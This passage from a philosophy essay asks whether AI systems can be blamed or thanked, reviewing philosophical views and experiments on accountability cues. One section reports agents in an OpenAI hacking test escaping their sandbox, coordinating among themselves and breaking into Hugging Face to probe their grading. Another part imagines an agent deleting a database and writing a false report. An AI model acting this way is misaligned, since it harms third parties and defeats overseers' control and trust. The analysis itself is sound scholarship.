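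Tollon thinks existing AI systems fall short in all three senses. They don't care about anything, so their actions can't express what they care about, and any values they seem to stand for come from the people who built and deployed them. They also cannot answer for their outputs, because explaining an output does not justify it. A diagnostic program can give a technical account of how it reached a recommendation, but the doctor has to say why that was a good enough reason to operate. And holding AI systems to account makes no sense while they cannot weigh anyone's interests. Tollon gets angry at his phone when it freezes and makes him miss a discount on running shoes. His anger is natural, since the phone frustrated his goal, but anger that seeks retribution would be absurd.

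The philosopher Daniel Tigard has proposed a more modest standard, technological answerability. A system meets it if it can recognise that a person is demanding an answer and respond accordingly. When Netflix suggests a show, for instance, a viewer could ask why and learn that the suggestion came from her viewing history or from a sponsorship deal. Tollon worries that such answers might satisfy people, because a company could supply soothing ones that gloss over what is wrong with its product.

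His worry has become more pressing. Chat assistants now produce text that reads like a justification for nearly anything, including the user's interests and an account of the alternatives. But that text may not describe what actually produced the output, and the user usually has no way to tell. So a system can more than meet Tigard's standard without being answerable in Shoemaker's sense.

### Whether something that feels nothing can be blamed

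Véliz (2021) argues in *Moral zombies* that algorithms are not moral agents because they cannot feel. She imagines creatures that behave exactly as we do, giving to charity and betraying their friends, but have no conscious experience. These moral zombies could do good and harm, as a hurricane can, without being moral agents. She argues that you need to have felt pain to understand what it means to inflict it, and that a being that feels nothing cannot value anything and so cannot act for moral reasons.

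Véliz gives the example of a robot that offers to carry people's heavy shopping. On her view, a woman's aching arms only trigger an instruction in the robot and are not a reason for it to help. The robot also can't ask whether its makers gave it a good goal. Véliz also mentions software that finds customers for expensive, low-quality American colleges by looking for people in poor postcodes who have clicked on adverts for payday loans. A decent person with that job might resign, but the software has no means of objecting.

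Part of this argument is out of date. Véliz wrote that nobody can persuade an algorithm by giving it good reasons, and that one can only program it. People now change what language models do by typing reasons, and a model will sometimes refuse a task on moral grounds. She could reply that a refusal is a product of training, but then her case would rest on the claim that only a being that feels can understand harm, which is harder to establish than a claim about what machines fail to do. Someone born unable to feel physical pain can surely learn that it is wrong to burn people. Véliz could answer that this person has known fear and grief. Human cases won't settle the question, because it is hard to find a person who has felt nothing.

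Strawson's framework leads to a similar verdict for different reasons. On a strict reading, full members of the moral community must be able to feel the reactive attitudes, see other people's as demands for a certain kind of regard, and respond to those demands. Pamela Hieronymi adds that the capacities ordinary among actual members set the standard. Since ordinary members have emotions, and resentment requires emotion, a machine that only imitates these responses is exempt, however good the imitation. Blaming it would be like blaming a coffee table for a bruised knee. A machine with a real will and real emotions would be different, even if it were made of silicon. Some people worry that imitators will one day be common enough to lower that standard. The Strawsonian reply is that we would not start resenting toddlers if children became a much larger share of the population.

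The comparison with companies, however, suggests that AI systems might be responsible agents. People resented the tobacco companies that lied about cigarettes, and the philosopher Deborah Tollefsen argues that they were right to resent the companies as well as the executives. She thinks that a group's behaviour can show ill will and that groups can take part in moral argument, because they have procedures for deliberating together. Courtenage (2023), in *Intelligent machines, collectives, and moral responsibility*, asks whether machines could be responsible too if companies, which are not human either, already are. Christian List, discussed earlier, has also drawn this parallel between companies and AI.

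The parallel with companies does show that an agent need not be human to be responsible. But it supports the case for responsible chatbots less than it seems to, because companies have people in them. When an angry customer writes to a chemical firm, somebody reads the letter, understands the complaint and can argue for changing the rules. The firm may be responsible without having feelings of its own, but it relies on employees who have them. A defender of responsible machines needs an example of a responsible agent with no people inside it.

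Antill (2024), in *Robots and reactive attitudes*, argues that a functionally sophisticated AI could be a fitting object of reactive attitudes such as love, and so of moral concern, even if it lacked consciousness. Love is an awkward example for questions about blame, because Strawson allowed some kinds of love within the objective stance. It might therefore be fitting to love a machine but a mistake to resent it. Semler's argument for moral agency without consciousness, as MINT Lab summarizes it, offers better support for the view that an AI could be a fitting object of blame.

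In *Don't blame AI for its mistakes*, the philosopher of technology Jan Wasserziehr holds that AI cannot be morally responsible. He warns that humanising these tools makes it easier for the people who build them, who have commercial interests, to avoid responsibility. He may well be right about this danger, but it doesn't settle whether a future machine could be morally responsible, because a dangerous belief can still be true.

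For systems already in use, the dispute over consciousness matters less than it may seem. Véliz, Tollon and the strict Strawsonians deny that these systems are responsible agents. Semler and Antill argue only that AI systems could be, and one can accept their arguments while doubting that any current chatbot grasps a moral demand.

### If blaming makes it so

Strawson thought that resenting, forgiving and thanking one another are a large part of holding people responsible, and that philosophers were wrong to look for a basis for responsibility that we must establish before we can resent anyone. A stronger version of this idea threatens the extended policy. If the practice of blaming is what makes something responsible, then a designer who gets everybody to blame a chatbot has made it blameworthy. Her accountability cues then can't mislead anyone, because there is no independent fact about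 whether the chatbot is responsible.

In the debate about which beings deserve moral consideration, David Gunkel and Mark Coeckelbergh defend a view of this sort. They argue that we should stop searching machines for hidden properties such as consciousness and look instead at the relationships people have with them. Pasandi and Pasandi (2026) build on this work in *Alignment Is Not Enough*. They argue that nobody can verify an artificial system's inner life, so a rule that requires verification first leaves millions of people's attachments to chatbots unregulated. They also cite an experiment with 1,163 participants in which a physical body, helpful behaviour, autonomous decisions and emotional expression increased moral consideration for AI, and they take this as a sign that the public already thinks about AI in terms of relationships.

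Pasandi and Pasandi write about whom we owe consideration, but their approach can also be applied to blame. Coeckelbergh has urged people to study the circumstances in which we attribute responsibility to machines rather than the machines' properties.

But a practice of holding something responsible can rest on a mistake about what it can do. Courts in medieval France tried pigs that had killed children, and hanged some of them. A thoroughgoing relationalist has to say that those pigs were responsible for as long as the custom lasted. It is much more natural to think that the judges were mistaken, because they treated the pigs as if they understood the law, though pigs have no such understanding.

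People also correct their own blame. They drop their resentment when they learn that the friend who insulted them was delirious, or that the stranger who shoved them had himself been pushed. They would have no reason to do this if their reactions alone determined whether someone was responsible. They treat whether resentment is justified as depending on facts about the other person.

A relationalist can still point out that the practice of holding agents responsible determines which capacities count. That seems right, and it is part of Hieronymi's reading of Strawson. But a convention can set a standard without determining who meets it. A fairground may choose 1.4 metres as the minimum height for a ride somewhat arbitrarily, but that choice doesn't affect how tall a child is. The extended policy needs only this distinction. A designer who gives a chatbot a trembling voice so that customers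 hold it to account hasn't thereby given it the capacities that responsibility requires.

Blame sometimes helps create the capacity for responsibility that it presupposes. Parents scold small children before the children can fully deserve it, and Tollon points out that they do so to help the children develop morally. Scolding a chatbot, by contrast, has no effect beyond the conversation unless the system stores it or the developer uses it in training. A machine that learned from blame as a child does would be a more appropriate target for it.

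The argument that we can't verify a machine's inner life is also weaker for blame than for care. Nobody knows how to check whether a machine suffers, but we can test, at least roughly, whether it keeps any record of last week, whether good reasons change what it does, and whether it takes into account people its user hasn't mentioned.

### The agents that broke into Hugging Face

In July 2026 a test at OpenAI went wrong in a way that challenges the conditions for responsibility. To measure how well its models could break into software, OpenAI set them a series of hacking exercises called ExploitGym, with some of the usual safeguards switched off. The models ran as agents, so they could carry out long sequences of actions on a computer without a person approving each one. Each agent was supposed to work alone, without internet access. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead*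 (2026) reports that the agents got round those controls and broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems and of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

Much of what outsiders know about the agents' conduct comes from METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR is a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. Two of its staff and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI reading transcripts. They found that about 1,200 agents had turned a shared software store into a message board and used it to exchange over 70,000 messages and files. About 700 took part in the attack on Hugging Face.

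Many of the agents on the board had exercises that were unintentionally impossible to solve. They soon worked out how to generate the answers anyway, but they expected the marking program to check how they had got them. According to METR, they attacked Hugging Face mainly to find clues to how the marking worked, not to steal answers. As far as METR could tell, OpenAI had never set up the check they expected.

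In late July, Fortune (2026) reported that the models may not have regarded the work as cheating, and quoted a Hugging Face employee, Adrien Carreira, who thought the agent "wasn't trying to break things". But a month later METR wrote that the agents "realized this activity was out of scope and unethical". METR found that they joined in because they thought the research would be useful to the group and were generally inclined to help their peers.

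The two accounts disagree about what the agents recognised, but much less about malice. An agent can disregard its victim's interests without bearing the victim a grudge. If a person had written that a break-in was unethical and then joined it to help some friends pass an exam, his lack of spite would hardly excuse him.

It is harder to say whether the agents were like that person. They had a fairly good degree of control, since OpenAI had set them hacking exercises but nobody told them to attack Hugging Face. The evidence that they responded to reasons is mixed. Of 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, over 90% quickly joined. But at least one concluded that the activity was malicious and stayed out. Another, which had found some of the login credentials used in the attack, vetoed a plan to trick people into giving access. Agents also influenced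 one another with appeals that look a lot like reasons. Some pressed others to run experiments that would probably ruin their own chances of passing, and one of these messages ended "please honor commit".

The agents described what they were doing in moral terms, and occasionally changed course when they did. This is more than Véliz's shopping robot could do, but it doesn't show that they grasped a moral demand. A model trained on enormous amounts of human writing will use the word "unethical" in roughly the right places whether or not it understands anything. The roboticist Noel Sharkey, whom Véliz quotes, calls such vocabulary "linguistic Trojan horses", because a word like "decide" brings a web of human meanings with it. METR's "realized" may be another example. METR's methods also limit the evidence. Its investigators had so much material that they had to give most of the reading to AI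 systems they describe as often unreliable, and they could not query the model that drove most of the attack.

The case for blaming the agents looks weakest on lasting identity. Some agents took names, the one that had started the main board designated a successor, and messages on the board would have survived even when an agent lost its own recent memory. But a large share of the runs ended at once around the start of 12 July, for reasons METR could not discover, a week before OpenAI noticed anything suspicious. OpenAI has since deactivated the research model behind most of the activity and closed it off even to its own researchers. GPT-5.6 Sol, which played a smaller part, is a product that people use for other things. Anyone who resents what the agents did would have to direct that resentment at processes that no longer exist, a model's stored weights, or a product name.

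There were people to ask, however. OpenAI's technical report describes a monitoring alert on 27 June, which responders traced to an earlier ExploitGym run that was using the software store as an improvised message board. On-call staff advised that the run need not be stopped. On 5 July, after the store had crashed, responders found that someone or something had taken administrator-level control of it. OpenAI took it offline and tightened the rules, and the hacking exercises resumed on 7 July, the day before agents got out again. OpenAI concedes that, with hindsight, some early signals could have prompted a faster response. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) says more bluntly that the company missed several warning signs and failed to act on them.

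How much blame the on-call staff deserve depends on the ordinary conditions for responsibility, chiefly knowledge, because according to OpenAI the leaders responsible for incident response did not see the significance of the message board. But nobody doubts that these conditions apply to the staff, who can remember the decision, give their reasons for it and be asked to do better.

### Autonomy without answerability

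The Hugging Face agents were about as autonomous as any software that outsiders have examined closely. This does not show that they were close to being answerable, because "autonomous" has two meanings. Engineers use it for a system that keeps going without human help. In this sense, Véliz remarks, a tornado is autonomous too. Moral philosophers use it for governing oneself by reasons that one can reflect on and endorse. A system can take on longer tasks, use more tools and work with less supervision without getting any closer to governing itself in this way.

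The table applies the conditions to four systems. The coding agent is the kind that a software company in 2026 leaves to work on its programs for hours at a time. In a June progress report, METR (2026) found that agents facing hard tasks routinely took deceptive or overreaching actions to complete the work or appear to have completed it, though it knew of no agents that had taken egregious steps to gain long-term power outside artificial scenarios. The AI person is an imaginary system that remembers its past, understands why promises are binding, and cares about the people it deals with.

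| | Customer-service bot | Coding agent of 2026 | Hugging Face agents | Imagined AI person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engineers' autonomy | Low | High | Very high | High |
| Control | Little, since the company fixes what it can offer | Chooses its own steps within the permissions it has | Considerable, as nobody directed the attack | As much as an adult human |
| Knowledge | Whatever is in the customer's file | Good on the code, patchy on who depends on it | Described the attack as out of scope, but was wrong about the marking | As much as an adult human |
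| Response to reasons | Only to requests the company planned for | Good with technical reasons, but may cut corners on hard tasks | Responded to peers, and seldom stopped for moral reasons | Yes |
| Grasp of moral demands | No | Unproven | Unproven | Yes |
| Good or ill will | No | Unproven | Helped peers and disregarded the victim, if this counts as will at all | Yes |
| Lasting identity | Ends with the chat | Ends with the job, apart from logs and notes | Names and a shared board, but the runs have ended | Yes |
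| Who should answer | The company | The developer, and whoever gave it the job | OpenAI | The AI person, with anyone else at fault |

In the column for the AI person, I assumed that it has cares, which for Véliz and the strict Strawsonians must involve feeling. Their arguments would rule out holding an AI responsible if it felt nothing but weighed people's interests as carefully as a caring person would, whereas Semler's would leave room for it.

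If Manela is right about dolphins, gratitude requires fewer of these conditions than blame does. But praise and blame rely on much the same evidence about an agent's will. Some of the Hugging Face agents ran experiments that ruined their own chances in order to help the other agents, and a reader may feel some admiration for them. Anyone who thinks this sacrifice shows real good will should be prepared to accept that the agents' disregard for Hugging Face shows a real lack of it.

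The practical difference between autonomy and answerability is clear if the coding agent deletes a customer database overnight and writes a test report claiming that all is well. It may be true that nobody told the agent to do this, which helps a manager judge how autonomous it was. But the explanation for why an agent with a known tendency to overreach had permission to delete the database has to come from whoever granted that permission, possibly the manager herself.

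## Design features that invite blame

Suppose the coding agent that deleted the customer database also leaves the manager a note: "I decided to clear out the old records. I knew the live database was off limits, but the tests kept failing and I panicked. It wasn't fair to your customers, and I deeply regret it. Max." The system's log already shows which command ran, when, and with whose permission. The note adds almost no information, but the manager will probably find it easier to be angry with the agent after reading it than after reading only the log.

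Nearly every phrase in the note is an accountability cue. A model of blame by the psychologist Bertram Malle and colleagues helps to distinguish the ways these phrases work. In the model, someone who learns of a harm considers who caused it and whether they did so on purpose. If the harm was intentional, the reasons of the person who caused it matter; otherwise, it matters whether that person had a duty to prevent the harm and was able to. Nguyen and colleagues turned parts of this model into yes-or-no questions to estimate how much fault each person in their stories deserved. The manager can find answers to most of these questions in Max's note before she thinks to ask them.

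### What the cues imply

Each cue implies that the system meets at least one of the conditions of responsibility. Some also imply that it can feel.

| Cue | Example | Condition it implies | Does it suggest feeling? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authorship | "I decided to clear out the old records" | Control, response to reasons | No |
| Knowledge | "I knew the live database was off limits" | Knowledge | No |
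| Motive | "I panicked" | A will that can be good, bad or careless | Yes, if the motive is an emotion |
| Moral judgement | "It wasn't fair to your customers" | Grasp of moral demands | Not by itself |
| Remorse | "I deeply regret it" | Grasp of moral demands, lasting identity | Yes |
| Named persona | "Max" at the foot of every note | Lasting identity | A little, and more with a face or voice |
| Visible independence | Working all night without asking anyone | Control | No |

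Authorship is the easiest cue to remove. "The cleanup step deleted the old records" gives the manager the same information as "I decided to clear out the old records", without suggesting that anyone weighed the alternatives. The knowledge cue removes the excuse of ignorance. A pharmacist who admits that she read the label can't use that excuse, and "I knew" seems to put Max in the same position. The manager instead needs to know that the agent's instructions contained the rule and it deleted the data anyway, because this shows her that a written rule isn't enough protection.

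"I panicked" is an odd accountability cue because it may well reduce blame. We go easier on people who panic, since panic doesn't show contempt. But only a responsible agent needs an excuse, and the four-year-old behind the pharmacy counter is exempt from blame without one. A cue can therefore make users less angry while misleading them about whether the system is a responsible agent, and a designer who only counted complaints would miss this.

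One way to tell accountability cues from sentience cues is to imagine that the manager learns one more fact about the agent. If she learned that Max feels nothing, "I deeply regret it" would look false, but that fact alone would not make "I decided" look false. If she learned instead that Max can feel but understands right and wrong no better than a mouse does, a whimper could still be honest, but "It wasn't fair to your customers" could not. Remorse would look false in either case, because regretting a wrong requires both understanding that it was wrong and minding about it. A designer who adds remorse to a system that lacks both capacities therefore misleads the manager about both, and she may resent Max and also feel sorry for him.

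The name creates a separate problem because a software company can replace the model behind Max without changing anything the manager sees. Her grudge or forgiveness then passes to a system that had nothing to do with the database. Unlike all the other cues, visible independence may be accurate, since nobody told the agent to delete the records. Rewriting its notes won't change that, and few customers would buy an agent that had to ask permission at every step. Its independence misleads people only if they conclude that a system that acts without supervision must also understand what it owes to others.

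### Acting without being told

Much of the research on blaming machines compares a machine with a human who does the same thing, and the results conflict. Among the studies that Nguyen and colleagues review, Awad and colleagues found that when both members of a driving team made a mistake, people blamed the automated driver less than the human. Franklin and colleagues found that people blamed automated drivers more than human ones in all the situations they tested. Neither result helps a designer much, because a designer needs to know how adding a cue to a machine changes how much people blame it.

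One experiment makes roughly this comparison for independence of action. Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, gave about 160 people in Britain and the United States one of three versions of a story in which an AI system hacks into bank accounts. In the first, the user tells the system to make money by hacking. In the second, the user only asks it to make money, and the system chooses hacking as the method. In the third, the system also chooses the goal, having worked out that money would increase its influence in society. Participants rated the AI and the user separately for blame, from 0 to 100.

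The AI's average blame was 47 when it followed orders, 74 when it chose the method and 73 when it chose both the method and the goal. Participants blamed the user far more than the AI when the AI followed orders (a standardised difference of 0.96). They blamed the AI moderately more than the user when it chose the method (0.48) or both the method and the goal (0.44). An earlier run of the version in which the AI chose only the method, with 50 other people, had similar results, with average blame of 78 for the AI and 45 for the user.

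Surprisingly, the power-seeking AI received no more blame than the one that merely picked a bad method. The scale had room for a higher rating: when Carro and Lagnado swapped the roles, so that an AI asked a human to make money and the human decided to hack the banks, participants rated the human's blame at 94. People seem to mainly ask who chose the harmful step, and to care less about the agent's deeper ambitions once they know. If so, accountability cues about method ("I found a quicker way to do this") may attract as much blame as more dramatic ones about goals.

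The swapped roles also show that people make some allowance for machines, since the AI got about 20 points less blame than the human for the same decision. Philosophers such as Tollon and Véliz would want a much larger allowance. Participants seem to have meant more by "blame" than that the AI caused the damage. Carro and Lagnado asked about causation too, and the AI's ratings for causation and blame were close when it chose the method (80 and 74) but further apart when it followed orders (62 and 47). Participants apparently thought that an obedient machine could cause a loss without being equally to blame for it.

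Carro and Lagnado also split the AI into two parts, a language model that planned the theft and a software tool that carried it out step by step under the model's direction. When the user had asked only for money, the tool received more blame than the model, 79 against 70. If blame followed control, the model would have received more. Carro and Lagnado suggest that people attach more weight to whichever part is closer to the harm. The practical lesson for designers is that users may care more about what they see a system do than about where the decision came from.

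Other research on autonomy mostly agrees. *Who is responsible?* reviews an experiment by Furlough and colleagues in which participants blamed a robot portrayed as non-autonomous about as much as they blamed environmental factors. They blamed a robot portrayed as autonomous almost as much as the human working with it. However, the same review cites another study whose participants gave more responsibility to partners with less perceived agency, whether human, computer or robot.

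Carro and Lagnado's stories state explicitly how independent the AI was, but a real user has to infer this from what the product displays. An agent might list its plan step by step, show a message that it is "thinking", or present only the finished work. The results support the claim that believing a system acted independently raises blame, but they don't show which of these displays produces that belief.

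### A name, a face and the word "I"

The best-known experiments on humanlike design and angry users predate modern chatbots. *Blame the Bot* (2022), by Crolic, Thomaz and colleagues, begins with records from a mobile phone company whose customer-service chatbot was a cartoon young woman with a name, a biography and a list of likes and dislikes. Every customer met the same character, so the researchers couldn't compare her with a plainer one. Instead, they counted how often customers used her name, which they took as a sign of treating her like a person. In 34,639 rated chats, customers whose messages contained angry words gave lower ratings the more they used her name. In the other chats, using the name made no significant difference.

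People who use a chatbot's name may differ from other customers in many ways, so the team followed up with experiments. In one, 197 people imagined that they had bought a camera for a trip and that it had arrived broken. Some read a version designed to make them angry, with a late delivery and a long wait on hold. Half the participants then dealt with "the Automated Customer Service Center" and half with "Jamie, the Customer Service Assistant", who had a face and wrote in the first person. Angry participants gave Jamie 2.1 stars out of 5 and the automated centre 2.6, while participants who read the neutral version rated the two about equally. In a parallel study, sad participants gave Jamie 2.5 stars and the automated centre 1.9. The same humanlike features can therefore raise or lower a system's ratings, depending on the customer's mood.

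Jamie combined a name, a face and first-person language. A further experiment with 365 angry participants partly separated these features by adding a version of Jamie without the face. When the chat left the problem unresolved, participants rated the company 5.1 out of 7 after dealing with the automated centre, 4.7 after the faceless Jamie and 4.3 after the full Jamie. Only the difference between the automated centre and the full Jamie was statistically significant, so the experiment doesn't show whether a name and the word "I" are enough to lower ratings of the company. In a pretest, people rated the automated centre 2.4 for humanlike qualities, the faceless Jamie 4.1 and the full Jamie 4.4, so most of the humanlike impression came from the name and first-person language rather than the face.

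Despite the title of their paper, Crolic and colleagues did not ask participants how much they blamed the bot. They measured satisfaction, opinions of the company and intentions to buy. Angry participants were less willing to buy the camera after meeting Jamie (2.7 out of 7, against 3.6), so the penalty fell on the firm. The researchers think that a humanlike chatbot raises customers' expectations and that angry customers punish the company when the chatbot disappoints them. This may be right, though their statistical test only partly supported it. If so, the problem was that Jamie seemed more competent than it was, and a customer can be disappointed by a machine that is less capable than she expected without thinking that it wronged her.

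Like a face on a screen, a physical body may affect how much people blame an AI. Ladak, Wilks and colleagues (2025), in *Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars*, cite an experiment by Monroe and colleagues in which an "AI in a human body" received more blame for breaking norms than an "advanced robot" did. The persona's apparent gender can also change how people react to it. *Who is responsible?* cites a study in which men liked male robots that refused morally questionable commands but didn't like female robots that did so. That study measured liking, not blame, but it suggests that a cue's effect depends on the persona that gives it.

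All of these experiments changed how a system presents itself. Journalists and companies also describe AI systems in humanlike terms, but this seems to matter less, at least in the short run. In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) gave Americans seven or eight pages of articles about language models or recommendation systems. One version said that nobody fully understands how the models "think and make the decisions they do", where the other mentioned only "the mechanisms behind them". Before and after reading, participants considered short stories about harm involving AI and ranked the user, the developer or deployer, and the AI by responsibility.

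Hou and colleagues compared the two versions with a Bayes factor, which measures whether the data fit better with an effect or with no effect. With both technologies pooled, the data favoured no effect on any of the three rankings. For language models alone, the result for the AI's ranking was inconclusive. To check that a short reading session could change minds, they gave 97 of their 815 participants alarming articles about the dangers of AI. These readers became much gloomier about AI's effect on society and less confident in safety testing. But the articles did not clearly change how responsible they thought the AI was, and the data favoured no change for the user and the developer. The ranking may therefore have been too blunt to register a modest change. A participant who already ranked the AI last could not rank it lower, and one who came to blame it a little more might still have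 ranked it last.

These results shouldn't reassure a designer much, because reading that a model "thinks" is very different from receiving a note from Max about your own database. Hou and colleagues distinguish their question from research on how chatbots refer to themselves, and they leave open whether years of exposure to such language might have an effect that one session does not.

### Feeling, warmth and moral language

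Ladak and colleagues asked 975 Americans to rate a selection from 26 things, including 14 AI systems, animals, a corporation, a rock and an adult human. Participants saw a picture and a two-sentence description of each one. They rated how far it could plan and control itself, and how far it could feel pleasure and pain. They also rated, on scales from 0 to 100, how wrong it would be for the thing to harm a person and how far it would deserve to be held morally responsible for a bad outcome. The average of these last two ratings was the measure of moral agency.

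The AI systems' moral agency scores ranged from 23 for the Roomba, a robot vacuum cleaner, to 55 for a Tesla with Full Self-Driving software, the same as a chimpanzee. An adult human scored 94. The next highest AI systems after the Tesla were Wysa, a mental health chatbot with a cartoon penguin for a body, Sophia, a robot with a human face, and Replika, a companion chatbot. These three are among the most expressive systems on the list. Cicero, a program that negotiates and deceives to play the board game Diplomacy, scored highest of the AI systems for planning and self-control, but scored higher than only two of them on moral agency.

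These scores may depend as much on the harm a system could do as on what the system is like. A car can kill someone and a mental health chatbot can cause real psychological damage, whereas Cicero plays a board game. Ladak and colleagues raise this possibility. A participant could also answer that it would be terribly wrong for a Tesla to hit a child while thinking of Tesla's engineers rather than the car. The researchers ran a further analysis and think this is unlikely to explain their findings.

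Participants gave higher moral agency scores to the AI systems they thought could feel more. Each extra point for feeling went with about a quarter of a point more moral agency, almost the same as for each extra point of planning and self-control. There was no such link for the animals, people and objects. Outside AI, people seem to understand that a being such as a cat can feel without being responsible for what it does. With AI, they appear to conflate feeling with responsibility, much as Pauketat and colleagues' participants took a sentient AI to be more autonomous.

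If this is right, cues that make an AI system seem sentient also make it seem somewhat more accountable, so a designer who gave a companion robot a convincing wince would make it easier to blame. But the evidence is correlational, and some participants may have rated machines generously on every question. Ratings of planning and feeling together explained only 11% of the variation in ratings of AI systems' moral agency. The weak link that Nguyen and colleagues found between perceived mind and fault is another reason for caution.

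Ladak and colleagues give designers advice that is very close to the extended policy, and closer than the proposal in *Who is responsible?* about robots and social identity. They suggest that the safest approach may be to build AI systems so that people attribute no more and no less moral agency and patiency to them than they have. They want designers to follow this rule in high-stakes settings and treat it as a starting point elsewhere. They credit the rule to Schwitzgebel and Garza, and recommend it without defending the step from moral patients to responsible agents.

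Warmth is easier to vary in a controlled way than feeling, because a developer can set it with a written instruction to the model. In *Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model Interactions*, Kadambi, D'Elia and colleagues (2026) did this with Google's Gemini 2.0 and 115 participants, mostly students. For 58 participants, they varied the chatbot's warmth and competence, each at three levels. For the other 57, they varied two kinds of empathy, working out what the user feels and sharing the feeling. Going from the lowest to the highest warmth raised the chatbot's human-likeness rating by 1.3 points on a seven-point scale, while competence had no significant effect. Each kind of empathy raised it by about half a point or slightly less. Most of the increase from warmth came between the lowest and middle settings, which suggests that making a very warm chatbot only fairly warm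 would do little to make it seem less human.

Kadambi and colleagues found that more competent chatbots frustrated people less, but they did not measure blame, and nothing in their chats went badly wrong. People can be frustrated without resenting anyone, so these results can't show whether warmth invites resentment when a chatbot does harm. A warm chatbot might attract more resentment, because the user thought it was on her side, or less, because she has come to like it.

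One would expect people to be most likely to see an AI as a responsible agent when it uses moral language. *New research reveals how humans judge the moral minds of artificial intelligence* (Dolan, 2026) describes an experiment by Lianshan Zhang and Mei Yin Zhao with 447 people in China, most of them young and well educated. Participants first had a twenty-turn conversation about stress with a chatbot that was either warm, with emojis and expressions of care, or formal and efficient. They then read a moral dilemma that was either fairly mild or a matter of life and death, and the chatbot recommended either harming one person to save more people or refusing to cause harm. Participants rated how able the chatbot seemed to make deliberate choices and be held accountable for them, and how able it seemed to care.

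Zhang told Dolan that she was surprised by how little the chatbot's style mattered on its own. A warmer chatbot did not automatically seem more caring, and a more competent one did not automatically seem more responsible. Style mattered more in combination with the type of dilemma and the chatbot's recommendation. In mild dilemmas, participants tended to see more moral feeling in the warm chatbot. In life-and-death dilemmas, they attributed more agency and more feeling to the formal one, particularly when it recommended sacrificing one person to save several. They also saw slightly more moral feeling in a chatbot that accepted such a sacrifice than in one that refused, perhaps because they took acceptance as concern for the people who would be saved.

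This is a problem for designers who hope to remove accountability cues by making a product sound less friendly. A hospital that replaced a chatty assistant with a brisk one to stop patients treating it as a moral adviser might find that they took its advice on grave decisions more seriously as a moral judgement. Dolan gives no effect sizes, so it is hard to say how much this would matter. *Is an Intelligent Machine a Moral Machine?* reports nine preregistered studies, with 3,895 participants in total, in which people who read about a more intelligent AI also expected it to be more moral. A system that displays competence may therefore seem to know right from wrong even if it uses no moral vocabulary.

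People may blame a machine more for acting immorally if they expect it to be moral, but none of these researchers tested this. The nearest evidence is an older study by Malle and colleagues, mentioned by Carro and Lagnado. In it, people blamed robots more than humans for declining to make the utilitarian choice in a moral dilemma, which suggests that people hold machines to different standards than humans. If so, a machine's display of moral judgement invites blame for reasons that have little to do with whether it resembles a person.

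### Ratings and resentment

Experimenters have isolated independence of action more cleanly than any other cue in Max's note, but only in written stories. Crolic and colleagues partly isolated a name and first-person language by removing the face, but they still tested the name and the word "I" together. Kadambi and colleagues isolated warmth and empathy, and Zhang and Zhao isolated style and moral stance, but neither study measured blame after a harm. No experiment seems to have isolated "I knew the rule" or "I panicked." Researchers have studied apologies more, mostly as a way to win users back after an error.

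The measures are a bigger problem, because the extended policy is about emotions. Carro and Lagnado asked for a number from 0 to 100, Hou and colleagues for a ranking, and Ladak and colleagues for a judgement about what a thing would deserve. Participants can answer all of these calmly. Some of the answers might count as blame on George Sher's unemotional account, but they don't show that anybody was angry with a machine. Crolic and colleagues did provoke anger, but they did so before the chatbot appeared, to sort participants, and then looked at how it affected ratings of the service and the company.

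Most of the harms, such as Carro and Lagnado's bank robbery, were also fictional and happened to other people. Someone who gives an imaginary hacker-AI 74 points for blame may feel nothing a few hours later, whereas a manager who has lost her customers' records could spend a week arguing with Max in her head.

An experiment closer to the manager's case would cause participants a small loss, for example by having an assistant delete half an hour of their writing. They would then receive notes that were identical except for one sentence, which would read "I knew I wasn't supposed to" for some participants and say that the instructions contained a rule against it for others. The researchers would ask how angry people were and with whom, whether they wanted an apology, and whether they had forgiven the assistant by the next day. They would also have to ask whether participants thought the assistant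 had wronged them or merely malfunctioned, since people get angry in both cases. An ethics committee might reasonably require the researchers to restore the deleted writing.

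## Design features that invite gratitude and credit

Suppose the coding agent then restores most of the customer records. The next morning the manager finds a second note: "I spent the whole night digging through old backups. It was a slog, but I wasn't going to let you down. I love working with you! Was that helpful? It would mean a lot to hear it. Max." The agent could instead have reported "Restored 41,200 of 41,350 records from Monday's backup. 150 are still missing." Either message would relieve the manager, but only the first would give her the impression that she owes somebody thanks.

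### Gratitude, gladness and good manners

If she types "thank you", she may simply be glad to have the records back, as people are glad of dry weather on a wedding day. Philosophers disagree about whether this feeling is really gratitude. Michael Rush sees a growing consensus that it is, and Sean McAleer argues in *Propositional Gratitude* that it is more basic than gratitude to a person. The extended policy doesn't need to settle this dispute, because being glad about the records implies nothing about Max.

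Gratitude to someone presents them as having acted from good will. If a thief steals a car whose brakes were about to fail, the owner can be glad of the theft without owing the thief gratitude. Some philosophers add that the benefactor must have helped freely, at some sacrifice, and beyond what duty required. Others reject the last two conditions. Most people would thank a stranger who stopped after a crash, even if he had a duty to stop.

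For Tollon, Véliz and the strict Strawsonians, Max has no good will, so gratitude to Max doesn't fit. Semler and Antill allow that a future machine could deserve thanks. Gratitude to Max might be fitting today on the views of Karen Bardsley and McAleer, who both doubt that a benefactor has to be an agent. Their views could justify the manager's gratitude to Max as a useful tool, but not the note, because the slog and devotion it describes are made up.

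She may also type "thank you" without feeling much, as people do when they end a phone call. *From Retrieval to Synthesis* (2026) found that messages thanking ChatGPT often came at the end of a successful exchange. It classes them as "parasocial maintenance moves", meaning ways of maintaining a one-sided relationship. But one of its examples, "okay thank you", could just as well be ordinary manners.

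Such courtesy may be rarer than people report. The Wall Street Journal's *AI Doesn't Care if You're Polite to It. You Should Be Anyway* cites a December 2024 survey in which about 67% of American AI users said they were polite to it. *Human–AI Collaboration at Scale* (Shao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) used an AI system to classify the tone of 249,834 conversations with the chatbot Claude from April and May 2026. The system classed 81.5% of the users as blunt, 11.6% as neutral and 5.6% as polite, a category that covers "please" and hedging as well as thanks. The gap between the two figures for politeness is wide, but they measure different things. A user who types ten bare requests and one "thanks" might count as polite in the survey and blunt in the classification.

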